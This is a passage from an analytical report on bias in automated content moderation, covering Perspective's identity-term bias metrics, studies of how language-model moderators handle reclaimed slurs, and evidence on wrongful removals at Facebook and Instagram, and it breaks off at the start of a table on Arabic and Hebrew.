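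A low BPSN AUC suggests over-flagging, and a low BNSP AUC suggests missed abuse. In the earlier example, a classifier scores all harmless AAE texts at 0.6 and all harmful white-aligned texts at 0.5. Its BPSN AUC for AAE would be 0, although its AUC within each dialect is a perfect 1.

A smaller shift can raise a group's scores without putting any comments in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap. For harmless comments it is

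gap = ½ − P(a background comment scores above a comment about the group)

This measure is 0 when neither set tends to score higher, and 0.5 when comments about the group always score higher. The researchers applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using Dixon and colleagues' templates. Jigsaw had used the added-text repair to build the sixth version.

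| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless text, version 1 | Gap for harmless text, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic background sentence more than half the time. This rarely happened in version 6. But version 6 had a gap of 0.47 for "gay", which means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored above a harmless background sentence about 97 per cent of the time. A website that removed only the highest-scoring comments might never flag such a sentence, while one with a low threshold could flag many.

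Borkan and colleagues also had crowdworkers mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the Civil Comments, including through phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that contain no term from the list. They found more bias in these real comments than in the templates. Harmless comments scoring too high was the main problem, and the groups most affected included Black, gay and Jewish people. Version 6 did better than version 1 on comments of under 100 characters, the length of most of the text Jigsaw had added, but results changed much less across comments of all lengths. They did not improve for short comments about Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text.

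These results also depend on the raters, who labelled 28 per cent of the comments about homosexuality toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments. Many of the comments they labelled toxic may be real abuse, but if raters were too quick to call discussion of homosexuality toxic, the measured bias would understate the real bias. Goyal and colleagues later found, using Jigsaw data, that groups of raters were especially likely to disagree about comments that mention identity.

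### Drag queens and white nationalists

The Jigsaw tests sort comments by the groups they mention, not by who wrote them. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) compared speakers instead. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and found that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher overall toxicity levels than white nationalists' accounts.

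The researchers' explanation draws on linguistic studies of mock impoliteness, in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. A drag queen who calls a friend a "bitch" after a good performance may be paying a compliment, and learning to take such remarks lightly can prepare someone for genuine insults. When Dias Oliva and colleagues read the tweets, they found conventionally offensive words that had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. Perspective scored them without regard to that context.

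The comparison of accounts uses average scores, which are a poor guide to how many of an account's posts a platform would flag. Suppose every tweet by a drag queen scores 0.4, while nine out of ten tweets by a white nationalist score 0.2 and the tenth scores 0.9. The averages are 0.40 and 0.27. At a threshold of 0.7, which researchers have often used, a platform would flag none of the drag queen's tweets and a tenth of the white nationalist's.

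A higher average toxicity score does not prove that the scores are wrong. White nationalists can write politely, and a tool that measures rudeness may correctly score a profane joke above a calm argument for racial separation. This makes toxicity a poor measure of hate, but it doesn't show that the tool misjudges toxicity. A comparison of well-known accounts also depends on which ones the researchers choose, and doesn't give an error rate for LGBTQ users in general. The misread tweets are therefore better evidence of over-flagging than the ranking of accounts is. To estimate a false positive rate, someone who understands the speech would have to label a random sample of tweets and count how many of the harmless ones score above a given threshold.

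### Errors in both directions

Low toxicity scores for white nationalists are a problem whether or not drag queens are wrongly flagged. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both the harmful speech missed and the harmless speech flagged by five commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They sent the services more than five million queries drawn from four datasets.

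All five services under-detected implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name the group it attacks. One example from the test data is the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The services were especially poor at detecting implicit hate against LGBTQ people. They also over-flagged reclaimed slurs, counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), and harmless content about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

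Over-flagging and missed attacks can have the same cause. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. A classifier that does this will give too high a score to harmless mentions of a group and too low a score to coded attacks that avoid naming it. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Both errors harm LGBTQ people, since the services over-flag talk about them and miss attacks on them.

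The datasets were benchmarks, not samples of any platform's posts, so the results don't show how many errors would occur on a real site. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on choosing a threshold and disclose more about their services' limitations.

Under-protection can be worse in languages other than English. A study by Ghosh and colleagues, cited in the 2026 survey of Perspective, found that the tool scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A website that used one threshold for both languages would give Hindi speakers almost no protection from that word. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss abuse at the end of a long comment. Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit.

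### Jigsaw's account of its work

Jigsaw presents Perspective as a research effort that includes the study of bias. The company published its training data and built a public competition around the Civil Comments data for outside teams to try to reduce identity-term bias. Its researchers also reported results that were awkward for developers, including themselves. They found that common methods for removing bias from word representations can increase the bias of a classifier that uses those representations, and that small models trained to imitate large ones often have hidden drawbacks, especially in identity-based bias.

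In most of Jigsaw's examples of how to use Perspective, a person makes the decision. The New York Times used a moderation tool that helps human reviewers. Another tool gives people feedback on their comments as they type, and a browser extension called Tune lets readers choose how much toxicity they see. False positives do less damage here than when comments are removed automatically, though a writer who keeps getting warnings about harmless sentences may stop writing them.

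Dixon and colleagues made a similar distinction between a model's bias and the fairness of its use. If a website removes high-scoring comments, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with "gay" may appear sooner than others, which disadvantages the other writers. If the website publishes all the reviewed comments together, the bias may have no effect on writers.

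Hartmann and colleagues criticise Perspective at length, but they acknowledge that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much, and that no comparable evidence exists for competing closed services. They also note that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models on real posts, though it still did poorly.

### What the closure means for the evidence

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It will not help users move to another service, but it points to tools that Perspective inspired.

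Earlier results were already hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a fixed label that researchers could cite. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test language models. The number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Someone who repeated the drag queen study today and got a different result couldn't tell whether the tweets, the sample or the model had caused it.

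Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets and released the scores. Researchers will still be able to calculate false positive and miss rates at any threshold for datasets with suitable labels. But the archive contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so they will need to get the texts from the original sources, where some posts may no longer be available. They also can't use the archive to recover the scores that older versions would have given.

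After December, nobody will be able to score new sentences with Perspective. Researchers will therefore lose the most informative kind of test, which is to change one word, or rewrite a sentence in AAE, and see whether the score changes. Dixon and colleagues' experiment will still be repeatable because they published their code and used public Wikipedia data. Borkan and colleagues' comments and measures can still be used to test other classifiers, but not to run new tests on the Perspective models they compared.

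Some of Perspective's faults may outlast it. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from the three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns that it may score profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's free moderation service has a different weakness, because the company can change the model behind it without changing the name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

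Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the full annotation guidelines. Without these and a record of who the raters were, outsiders can measure Perspective's penalty on African American English in archived texts but can't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the comments they were given.

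## Reclaimed slurs under language-model moderators

With Perspective closing, platforms are turning to language models, which should in principle handle words whose meaning depends on context better than older classifiers do. Reclaimed slurs are a hard test because the same words can attack or affirm depending on who says them to whom. "I'm the freshest n\*gga in the room" is a cheerful boast from a Black writer but could be mockery from a white one, and nothing in the sentence shows which of them wrote it.

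Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group adopts a slur as an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use a slur among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable from outsiders, as with the n-word. A model can learn that "queer" is now usually harmless, but to classify uses of the n-word correctly it would often need information about the speaker.

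### Hand-written test sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 test cases, 81 of which include a reclaimed slur. The team interviewed 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote cases to test 29 abilities, such as recognising a threat or a reply that quotes hate to condemn it. They kept only cases where at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, so the labels are clear.

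The team tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja. The four systems correctly classified only 18.5 to 39.5 per cent of the reclaimed slurs, but at least 98 per cent of the harmless profanity, such as "I wish someone could get me the f\*ck out of here". The table gives the share of each kind of case that the systems flagged as hateful.

| Classifier | Hateful slurs | Reclaimed slurs | Harmless profanity |
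|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2017 collection | 60.4% | 60.5% | 1% |
| BERT, Founta collection | 41.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | 2% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | 0% |

All four language-model moderators flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the mix of slurs may differ between the two sets, but it provides no evidence that any of the moderators could distinguish reclaimed uses from hateful ones.

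Results also varied by word. SiftNinja got all 15 cases with "b\*tch" right and none of the other 66. The BERT classifier trained on the 2017 collection got 17 of the 19 cases with "n\*gga" right, but none of those with "queer" or two homophobic slurs. Davidson and colleagues' simpler classifier, trained on the same tweets, had labeled more than half of AAE tweets with "n\*gga" as hate speech, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

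Recent language models do far better on HateCheck as a whole. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four, and each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a model gets right. Reclaimed slurs have little effect on this score because they make up only 81 of the 1,165 harmless cases. A model that flagged every one of them and made no other mistake would still score 0.965. The study traced most of the remaining differences in over-flagging between groups to reclaimed slurs. It also found the opposite error, in which models classified misogynistic slurs as "personal dislike" but recognised the same sentences as hate when they targeted other groups.

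### One post, two possible authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) gave each post two labels, whereas HateCheck gives each sentence one. They selected 109 tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur without apparent malice, but Detoxify scored it as highly toxic. They made several versions of each tweet by swapping in different slurs for LGBTQ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur names, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not.

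The annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful if the author was an insider and 82.4 per cent harmful if the author was an outsider. A model given only the text has to give the same answer for both authors, so it must be wrong about one of them for about two-thirds of the posts.

Part of this gap comes from the instructions. Under the study's definition, using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority was harmful only if an outsider did it. An insider's post was harmful only if it caused fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators still used their judgement within these rules and were, for example, more lenient towards outsiders who quoted, discussed or objected to a slur.

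Dorn and colleagues gave three language models the same definition and measured two things:

precision = harmful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged

recall = harmful posts flagged ÷ all harmful posts

F1 is calculated from the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models first received only the text. In another version of the prompt, they were also told whether the author was an insider and given four worked examples with explanations.

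| Model | Prompt | Precision, insiders | Recall, insiders | Recall, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| | Author and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | Text only | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| | Author and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Text only | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| | Author and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

GPT-3.5 failed LGBTQ people both by flagging their harmless posts and by missing harmful posts from outsiders. When it was given only the text, its precision on insiders' posts was 0.18, little better than the roughly 0.16 that flagging every post would have given. It missed 36 per cent of the harmful posts by outsiders.

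The fuller prompt helped LLaMA 2 most. The model flagged fewer harmless posts by insiders and caught far more harmful ones by outsiders, though it also missed more of the few harmful posts by insiders. GPT-3.5 flagged fewer posts by insiders and outsiders alike. Naming the author's group had raised its recall on outsiders' posts to 0.80, but adding examples lowered it to 0.53.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on 464 posts whose wording, such as "some of us", shows that the author is an insider. No F1 score on these posts exceeded 0.24. Comparing that score with those for other posts is misleading, because the recall figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful, and precision, and with it F1, falls when harmful posts are rare. By the published figures, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60 per cent of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with roughly 80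 per cent of all harmless posts by insiders. It seems to have responded to such cues, but far too weakly.

### Three slurs and eight language models

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested more systems on real posts. They used 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had gathered from Twitter and existing datasets, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word ("bitch"). For each post, at least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled whether the slur was reclaimed, with instructions to assume that the author belonged to that community.

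The study compared four systems built for moderation with four general-purpose models: OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4o, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 with Llama 3.1, Google's ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and the Allen Institute's WildGuard with a small model called WildLlama. Perspective served as a baseline.

No system agreed well with the annotators' majority vote. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. The majority vote was "reclaimed" for about 59 per cent of the posts, so a program that always gave that answer would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat this, and only with a more detailed prompt. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models.

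WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and all but a few derogatory ones. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word. But its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, and an affectionate use between friends does neither. OpenAI's service made the opposite mistake with the b-word, giving many derogatory posts a hate score near zero.

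Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report each post. Perspective's scores matched the answers best when the annotators imagined an author from outside the group the slur targets. For the n-word, Perspective's score differed from the share who said yes by an average of 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective scored every post containing the n-word at 0.40 or higher.

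### Putting the policy in the prompt

A platform with a written policy can add an exception for reclaimed slurs in one sentence. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model built to apply whatever policy a platform supplies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the policy of the social network Bluesky to models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The wording of a policy also determines what counts as an error. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses one policy that allows slurs "without dehumanizing intent" and another that removes them "regardless of intent". The first protects reclaimed slurs only if the model can work out the intent. Under the second, deleting a reclaimed slur is correct enforcement, even if the model understands the post perfectly.

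Chance and Chang tested whether a more detailed prompt helps. In the basic prompt, they asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory without defining either term. In the longer one, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. They calculated F1 with "reclaimed" as the positive class, whereas Dorn and colleagues had used "harmful", so scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

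The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Most of Gemma 2's changed answers became correct, while most of the two Llama models' changed answers became wrong. The comparison excluded LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard because their output format doesn't change with the prompt. That limit may not apply to later versions, since *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes replacing Llama Guard 4's built-in policy with Bluesky's.

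Chance and Chang credit the definitions for these changes, but the longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had worked under the same assumption, which the basic prompt left out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models the assumption the annotators used. A third prompt, with the assumption but no definitions, would separate the two effects.

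The models' explanations changed more clearly than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Remarks specific to one slur, such as describing a use of the b-word as affectionate or playful, largely disappeared. A moderator who read these explanations might think the model had applied the policy carefully when it had only repeated its wording.

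ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates its policy and flags the post if that probability is above 0.5. When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. On average, the probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. But for the n-word, it fell almost equally for reclaimed (0.15) and derogatory (0.13) posts, and for the b-word, it fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

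F1 can rise this much without any improvement in telling the two uses apart. Suppose a program ignores the posts and calls some of them reclaimed at random. Its precision will be about 0.59, the share of posts that really are reclaimed, and its recall will be the share it picks. If it picks 36 per cent of the posts, F1 is

2 × 0.59 × 0.36 ÷ (0.59 + 0.36) ≈ 0.45

A classifier that labels a random 70 per cent of posts as reclaimed has an F1 of 0.64. One that labels every post as reclaimed has an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's with the amended policy. ShieldGemma's whole gain could therefore have come from flagging fewer posts. A platform that made the same change would wrongly flag fewer posts but also leave up more derogatory ones.

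### How reliable the labels are

The annotators barely agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for many annotators and missing answers. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Because agreement on the n-word was no better than random, the majority vote on those posts is close to arbitrary. Another panel from the same community might have labelled many of them differently, and no model could reliably match both panels.

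Disagreement among the annotators weakens the study's finding that models do worst on language reclaimed by Black people. The models' agreement with the annotators and the annotators' agreement with each other were both highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, so unreliable labels alone could produce the models' ranking. The result for WildGuard is much more reliable, because a system that flags nearly every post with a slur will over-flag reclaimed uses however people label them.

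The disagreement had several causes. One annotator took "B\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless. A transgender interviewee didn't use the f-word because they thought it was for gay men to reclaim. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.80 for insiders' posts, but they worked from a written definition of harm and labeled posts that the researchers had picked as probably harmless. The researchers also removed 88 cases on which annotators had given opposite answers.

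Chance and Chang sorted posts into only two categories, reclaimed and derogatory. They therefore counted posts that use "fag" for a cigarette or "bitch" for a dog as derogatory. A guard model that correctly did not flag such a post could be marked wrong.

The paper acknowledges other limits. With 100 posts per slur, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers also had to convert each system's output to "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so a post that LlamaGuard 3 labelled unsafe counted as derogatory. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots. Its results here don't show that it fails at that task, but they are a warning to any platform that would use it on social media posts.

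The language models were also old by late 2026. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and most of the models were small. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat newer evidence from a competition in which nineteen teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms in Italian, Spanish and English. The best English entry, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 with a database of reclaimed terms, had an F1 of 0.64, averaged over reclaimed and other uses. The organisers' much smaller baseline model got 0.58, and a program that never answered "reclaimed" would get about 0.48. Human agreement was low here too, with an alpha of 0.16 for English. Neither this result nor the high HateCheck scores establish how well the strongest current models read reclaimed slurs in real posts.

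### Telling the model who is speaking

If the author's identity can reverse the meaning of a post, the obvious remedy is to tell the model who the author is. Dorn and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Telling LLaMA 2 the author's group and showing it examples doubled its precision on insiders' posts and raised the share of outsiders' harmful posts it found from 54 to 81 per cent. Ordinary readers routinely use such knowledge, since they usually know something about the people they follow.

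Real platforms seldom have such clean information. In part of the MultiPRIDE competition, systems could also read the author's profile. Scores fell with profiles in 15 of the 24 cases that allow a comparison, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Some teams blamed profiles that contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to predict from each tweet and profile whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ community, then used the predictions to train part of their classifier. The classifier did no better than a simpler one given the same text. The language model labelled about 40 per cent of authors as affiliated, but fewer than 20 per cent of the tweets used a term in a reclaimed way, so even a correct prediction about the author would often not show how the tweet used the term.

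A model may also rely on identity where it should be irrelevant. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) gave models jokes about Chinese people and varied the races of the speaker and listener. The models judged the speaker malicious 73.1 per cent of the time when a white person told the jokes to a Black person, but 44.3 per cent of the time when a Black person told the same jokes to a white person, though the jokes targeted neither group. A moderator with this bias could excuse real abuse by one group and punish harmless remarks by another.

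Using authors' identities to judge slurs may harm privacy more than it improves accuracy. To do this widely, a platform would have to ask users about their race, sexuality and gender or infer them. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying someone as transgender can endanger a person who conceals it for safety. A leaked list of gay users would be dangerous in any country that punishes homosexuality. Tedeschini and Fasulo used inferred identities only in training, and acknowledge the risks of misclassifying people and profiling them without consent. Chance and colleagues reject any prediction of authors' identities because it supports surveillance. Users could declare their own identities instead, but abusers could lie, and the error rate would not improve for users who disclose nothing.

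Some alternatives need no data about the author. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge posts as a member of the targeted group would, and the model identified hate more accurately than when it took an outsider's view. That might reduce missed abuse, but the model would still have no information about who wrote a reclaimed slur. Chance and Chang suggest that human reviewers handle posts whose meaning depends on the speaker, and that the communities help write policy.

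A platform can also judge a slur by where it is posted instead of by the poster's identity. Moderators of a forum for Black users could allow the n-word without keeping a record of anyone's race. Lauwerends (2026), in *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*, describes a related arrangement at Blacksky, a social network for Black users, where members vote on new moderation labels. These include labels for anti-Black harassment, which Lauwerends says mainstream platforms often fail to act on. Local rules work less well once a post spreads, because readers elsewhere see the slur outside the setting that made it friendly.

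## Removed posts on Facebook and Instagram

A biased classifier suppresses people's speech only if a platform acts on its flags, and a removal is wrongful only if the platform's own rules allowed the post. Most of the public evidence on removals concerns Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, commissioned an outside assessment of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, and it lets the Oversight Board, which it set up, review some of its decisions. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding.

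### From a score to a deletion

Meta's classifiers scan and score posts before anyone reports them. Depending on the score, Meta takes no action, removes the post or queues it for human review. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), a reply to one of the Board's policy advisory opinions, lists three factors that set a post's place in the queue: how severe the suspected violation is, how widely the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta can also leave a post up but show it lower in people's feeds.

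Removing a post can lead to penalties for the whole account. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the consultancy that carried out the assessment, found that users who got strikes for wrongly removed posts became less visible. Meta can make such an account harder to find in search or place its posts lower in feeds. Meta tells users about the search restriction but not about the lower placement, so some people lose part of their audience without knowing it.

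Human review can narrow or widen the gap that a classifier creates. For posts that go to a reviewer,

wrongful removal rate = false positive rate × share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold × share of those removals that survive appeal

The table uses the invented classifier from the first section, which flags 10 per cent of harmless AAE posts and 2.5 per cent of harmless white-aligned ones. The table leaves out appeals and varies only how often reviewers uphold a wrong flag.

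| Wrong flags upheld, AAE | Wrong flags upheld, white-aligned | Wrongful removals, AAE | Wrongful removals, white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 60% | 20% | 6% | 0.5% | 12 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

The gap triples in the second row, where reviewers misread AAE, and closes in the third, where reviewers know it well. A laboratory test of the classifier would give the same result in all three cases.

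Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to retrain its classifiers and to reassess the accuracy of many of them, so when reviewers misread a dialect, their errors can affect both the retraining and the accuracy assessments.

### Published error rates

Outsiders can't calculate wrongful removal rates because they can't see the posts that Meta has removed. Meta's regular enforcement reports give the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. That share shows how much Meta relies on automation, but not how often the automation is wrong.

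The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) lists several earlier requests for error rates by language. Meta had declined one of them after a feasibility assessment and used location-based measures instead. The Board then asked for classifier performance data that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta replied that it would keep assessing its classifiers but did not intend to share such data, "due to a number of limitations" that it did not specify.

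Meta's internal measures were also coarse. It used to assess accuracy for its dangerous organisations policy only as a whole. The Board objected that a system could do well on average but badly on one kind of post. Meta says it now measures accuracy separately for different types of violation within that policy, which would reveal a problem with praise of terrorists, for example, but not necessarily with one dialect.

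In January 2025, Meta said that it had been removing millions of items a day, less than 1 per cent of what people posted, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. By these figures, the overall rate of wrongful removal was below two posts in a thousand. The rate could still be high for a small group. If a dialect accounted for 1 per cent of posts and Meta wrongly removed 5 per cent of those, these mistakes would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

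York and McSherry recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen included a statistic on mistakes in detecting terrorist content. Politico reported in 2021 that Meta's algorithms had incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. If this were the false positive rate, Meta would have deleted three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, which is not plausible. It more likely means that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts the algorithms deleted were non-violent. There is no matching figure for English to compare it with.

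The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic is not one of these languages, and the law does not require separate figures for dialects.

### Black and transgender users in the United States

Without access to Meta's records, researchers have asked users about removals. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 American adults through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They deliberately recruited many people from racial minorities, transgender and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people and conservatives. They asked participants whether, in the past year, any social media site had taken down their content or account "for reasons you disagreed with".

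| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white | 16% |
| White | | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |

The researchers then adjusted for age, income, education, politics and other characteristics. Transgender participants had 3.2 times the odds of losing content and 4 times the odds of losing an account. Black participants had 2.5 times the white participants' odds of losing an account, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.2. Their odds of losing content were 1.4 times as high, but the interval was 0.99 to 2.06, so there may have been no difference.

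A second survey asked people what posts had been removed. The researchers analysed 207 responses from people who were Black, transgender or conservative, and compared the descriptions with the sites' rules where they could. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants described posts that seemed to follow a site's guidelines but were removed as adult content. One was a photograph in which the participant had taped their chest as Tumblr's rules required. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had posts about racism or racial justice removed, compared with one of the 70 conservatives. Conservatives more often described posts that did break the rules, including misinformation such as false claims about Covid-19.

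Haimson and colleagues conclude that all three groups lose content or accounts unusually often, but for different reasons. They relied on what participants remembered and chose to describe, because they could not see the posts. The first survey counted only removals that people disagreed with, so a group quicker to dispute decisions would appear to have more removals. It also did not adjust for how much people post. The researchers themselves judged which posts had broken the rules, and they note that they are all politically liberal and none is Black.

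Fewer than half of the content removals were on Facebook, and fewer than a fifth were on Instagram. Participants attributed about 23 per cent of removals to volunteer moderators or other users with administrative powers, not to the platform. The survey also can't distinguish decisions made by a classifier from those made by the platform's employees.

Participants said almost nothing about dialect. Only three of the 207 described losing a post over a slur they had used for themselves, and 11 mentioned swearing or other language. Someone whose grammar or spelling had raised a classifier's score would probably not know it, so the survey can't rule out a dialect penalty. The survey is better evidence that platforms remove posts about race and gender than that they remove posts in AAE.

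### Facebook's research on race

NBC News reported in 2020, in a story that Haimson and colleagues summarize, that Facebook's own researchers had tested a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts in 2019. Under the proposed rules, Black users were 50 per cent more likely than white users to lose their accounts. Managers halted the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Facebook told NBC that it had stopped the work because the method was flawed.

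That objection could be serious. A company that doesn't record its users' race has to estimate it, and the earlier comparison of AAE scores with self-reported race shows how poor an estimate can be. But doubts about a method are a reason to improve it or to test the final rules another way. The published account also doesn't explain the gap, which could have come from a classifier's reaction to AAE, the topics people discussed or reports by hostile users.

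The second dispute concerned Facebook's hate speech policy, which prohibited attacks on people because of their race, whichever race that was. In *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, Thakur (2026) cites NBC and a 2021 Washington Post report to argue that this neutrality harmed Black users. The company's tools treated hate speech the same way whether the target was white or Black, although the abuse aimed at people of colour was more severe.

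A neutral rule can produce both errors this field tries to measure. If crude generalisations about white people or men are easy for a classifier to detect, it will catch many of them while missing more serious abuse in less obvious language. Several participants in Haimson and colleagues' survey had posts about men or white people removed. One had written "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted, and another had criticised white people in a discussion of racism. Some of these removals may have followed the policy correctly, so better classifiers alone would not prevent them.

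Facebook defended neutral rules by saying they had to work worldwide. Monika Bickert, its head of policy, told ProPublica in 2017 that imperfect outcomes were the reality of applying one set of policies to people with very different ideas of what is acceptable. To protect some groups more than others, Facebook would also have to decide which groups are vulnerable in each country, and sometimes determine who is speaking. Thakur, citing the Post's reporting, attributes the neutral rules to the company's desire to avoid criticism from conservatives.

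Both reasons could have influenced the policy, and neither requires a company to ignore how severe an attack is. In their survey paper, Haimson and colleagues reported that Facebook was by then overhauling its hate speech algorithms to try to reduce the bias.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed evidence on dialect and removal comes from Arabic. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Many users complained that Meta was suppressing Palestinian posts. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts censored on Facebook, describes similar claims that the company was deleting mostly pro-Palestinian content and restricting Arab accounts. Facebook responded that the content broke its rules.

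The Oversight Board asked for an independent investigation, and Meta commissioned BSR to conduct it. The consultants interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data on human and automated enforcement. Their report appeared in September 2022.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
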